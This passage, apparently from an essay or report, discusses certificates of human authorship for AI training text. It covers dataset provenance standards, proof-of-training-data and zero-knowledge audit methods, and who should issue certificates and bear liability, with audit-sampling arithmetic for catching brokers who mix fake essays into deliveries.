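A certificate can be useful even if the issuer claims no more than it knows. The certificate for the schoolteacher's old beekeeping essay might read: "The Internet Archive captured this text on 14 June 2015. No other institution confirms the date. The issuer infers human origin from the date and has not verified the author." One for a new essay might read: "The author wrote this text on 3 December 2026 in a supervised room without internet access, on a topic announced at the start. She used a spell-checker."

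A certificate should also carry a review date. A 2015 capture will still be good evidence in ten years, but a detector result from this year may mean little once new models come out.

### Provenance standards and proof of training

Certificates for single texts are of little use if they disappear when someone combines the texts into a dataset. Several groups already publish standard descriptions for datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, issued a set in 2024 with fields for a dataset's issuer, origin, dates, method of generation and permitted uses. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, has people record the sources and licences of existing datasets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large corpus of openly licensed text, used the Initiative's records to exclude model-generated text when choosing its task datasets.

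These descriptions depend on what somebody recorded or declared. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the Initiative itself documented missing and ambiguous information across widely used datasets. Even a developer's own rules can fail. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers allowed leading commercial models to write the user's side of training conversations but not the replies. When they audited the data, they found two places where text from those models had got in.

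A buyer may also want to know whether a developer trained on the certified data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for a procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a model. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built one that keeps a signed chain of records during training. The record for each step contains hashes of the data used and a compact summary of the model before and after the step. The system repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the model. If the checker has access to the training data, the records can show whether a particular text was used.

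This slowed training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, and the working version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program on its own computers.

Other methods use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that the model was trained on the dataset, and later answers auditors' questions about them. An auditor might ask what share of the texts had valid certificates. *ZKPROV* (2025) attaches a proof to a model's answer, showing that the model was trained on an authorised dataset.

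None of these methods can establish whether a person wrote the data. If the schoolteacher's certificate for an essay is false, even a perfect proof of training shows only that the developer trained on that essay.

### Who issues it, and who pays if it is wrong

No single body is well placed to issue every part of the certificate. An archive can state when it received a text, and a test centre can state what happened in a supervised session. A separate issuer could combine these signed statements without adding claims of its own. This issuer should not be the seller or the broker. Sellers should not choose their auditors either, because they would soon stop hiring an auditor who rejected many texts. Buyers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random.

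The writer should be liable for lying about her own work, but she can't compensate a developer for a spoiled dataset. The broker should guarantee each delivery, because he chooses the writers and profits from the volume. An archive or test centre should be liable for false or careless statements about what it observed. A developer who uses an essay with an "unknown" entry as certified human should bear that risk.

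The penalty for a single fake essay would have to be very large. If a fake earns $20, and an auditor checks one essay in 100 and recognises 60% of the fakes among those, the chance of getting caught is 0.6%. The penalty would have to exceed $3,300 to make cheating unprofitable. That is too much to demand from someone the auditor might have misjudged.

It would be fairer to withhold part of the broker's payment until an audit of the whole delivery. If all 1,000 essays are fake and the auditor checks ten, she will almost certainly catch one. But if the broker mixes one fake with every 19 genuine essays, she will catch him only 26% of the time. Checking 100 essays raises that to 95% and costs about $1,000 if a panel of readers does it. Before the broker loses the money, he and the writers should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it with drafts or a supervised session. If a certificate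 turns out to be wrong, the issuer should revoke it publicly so that anyone else who bought the essay can find out.
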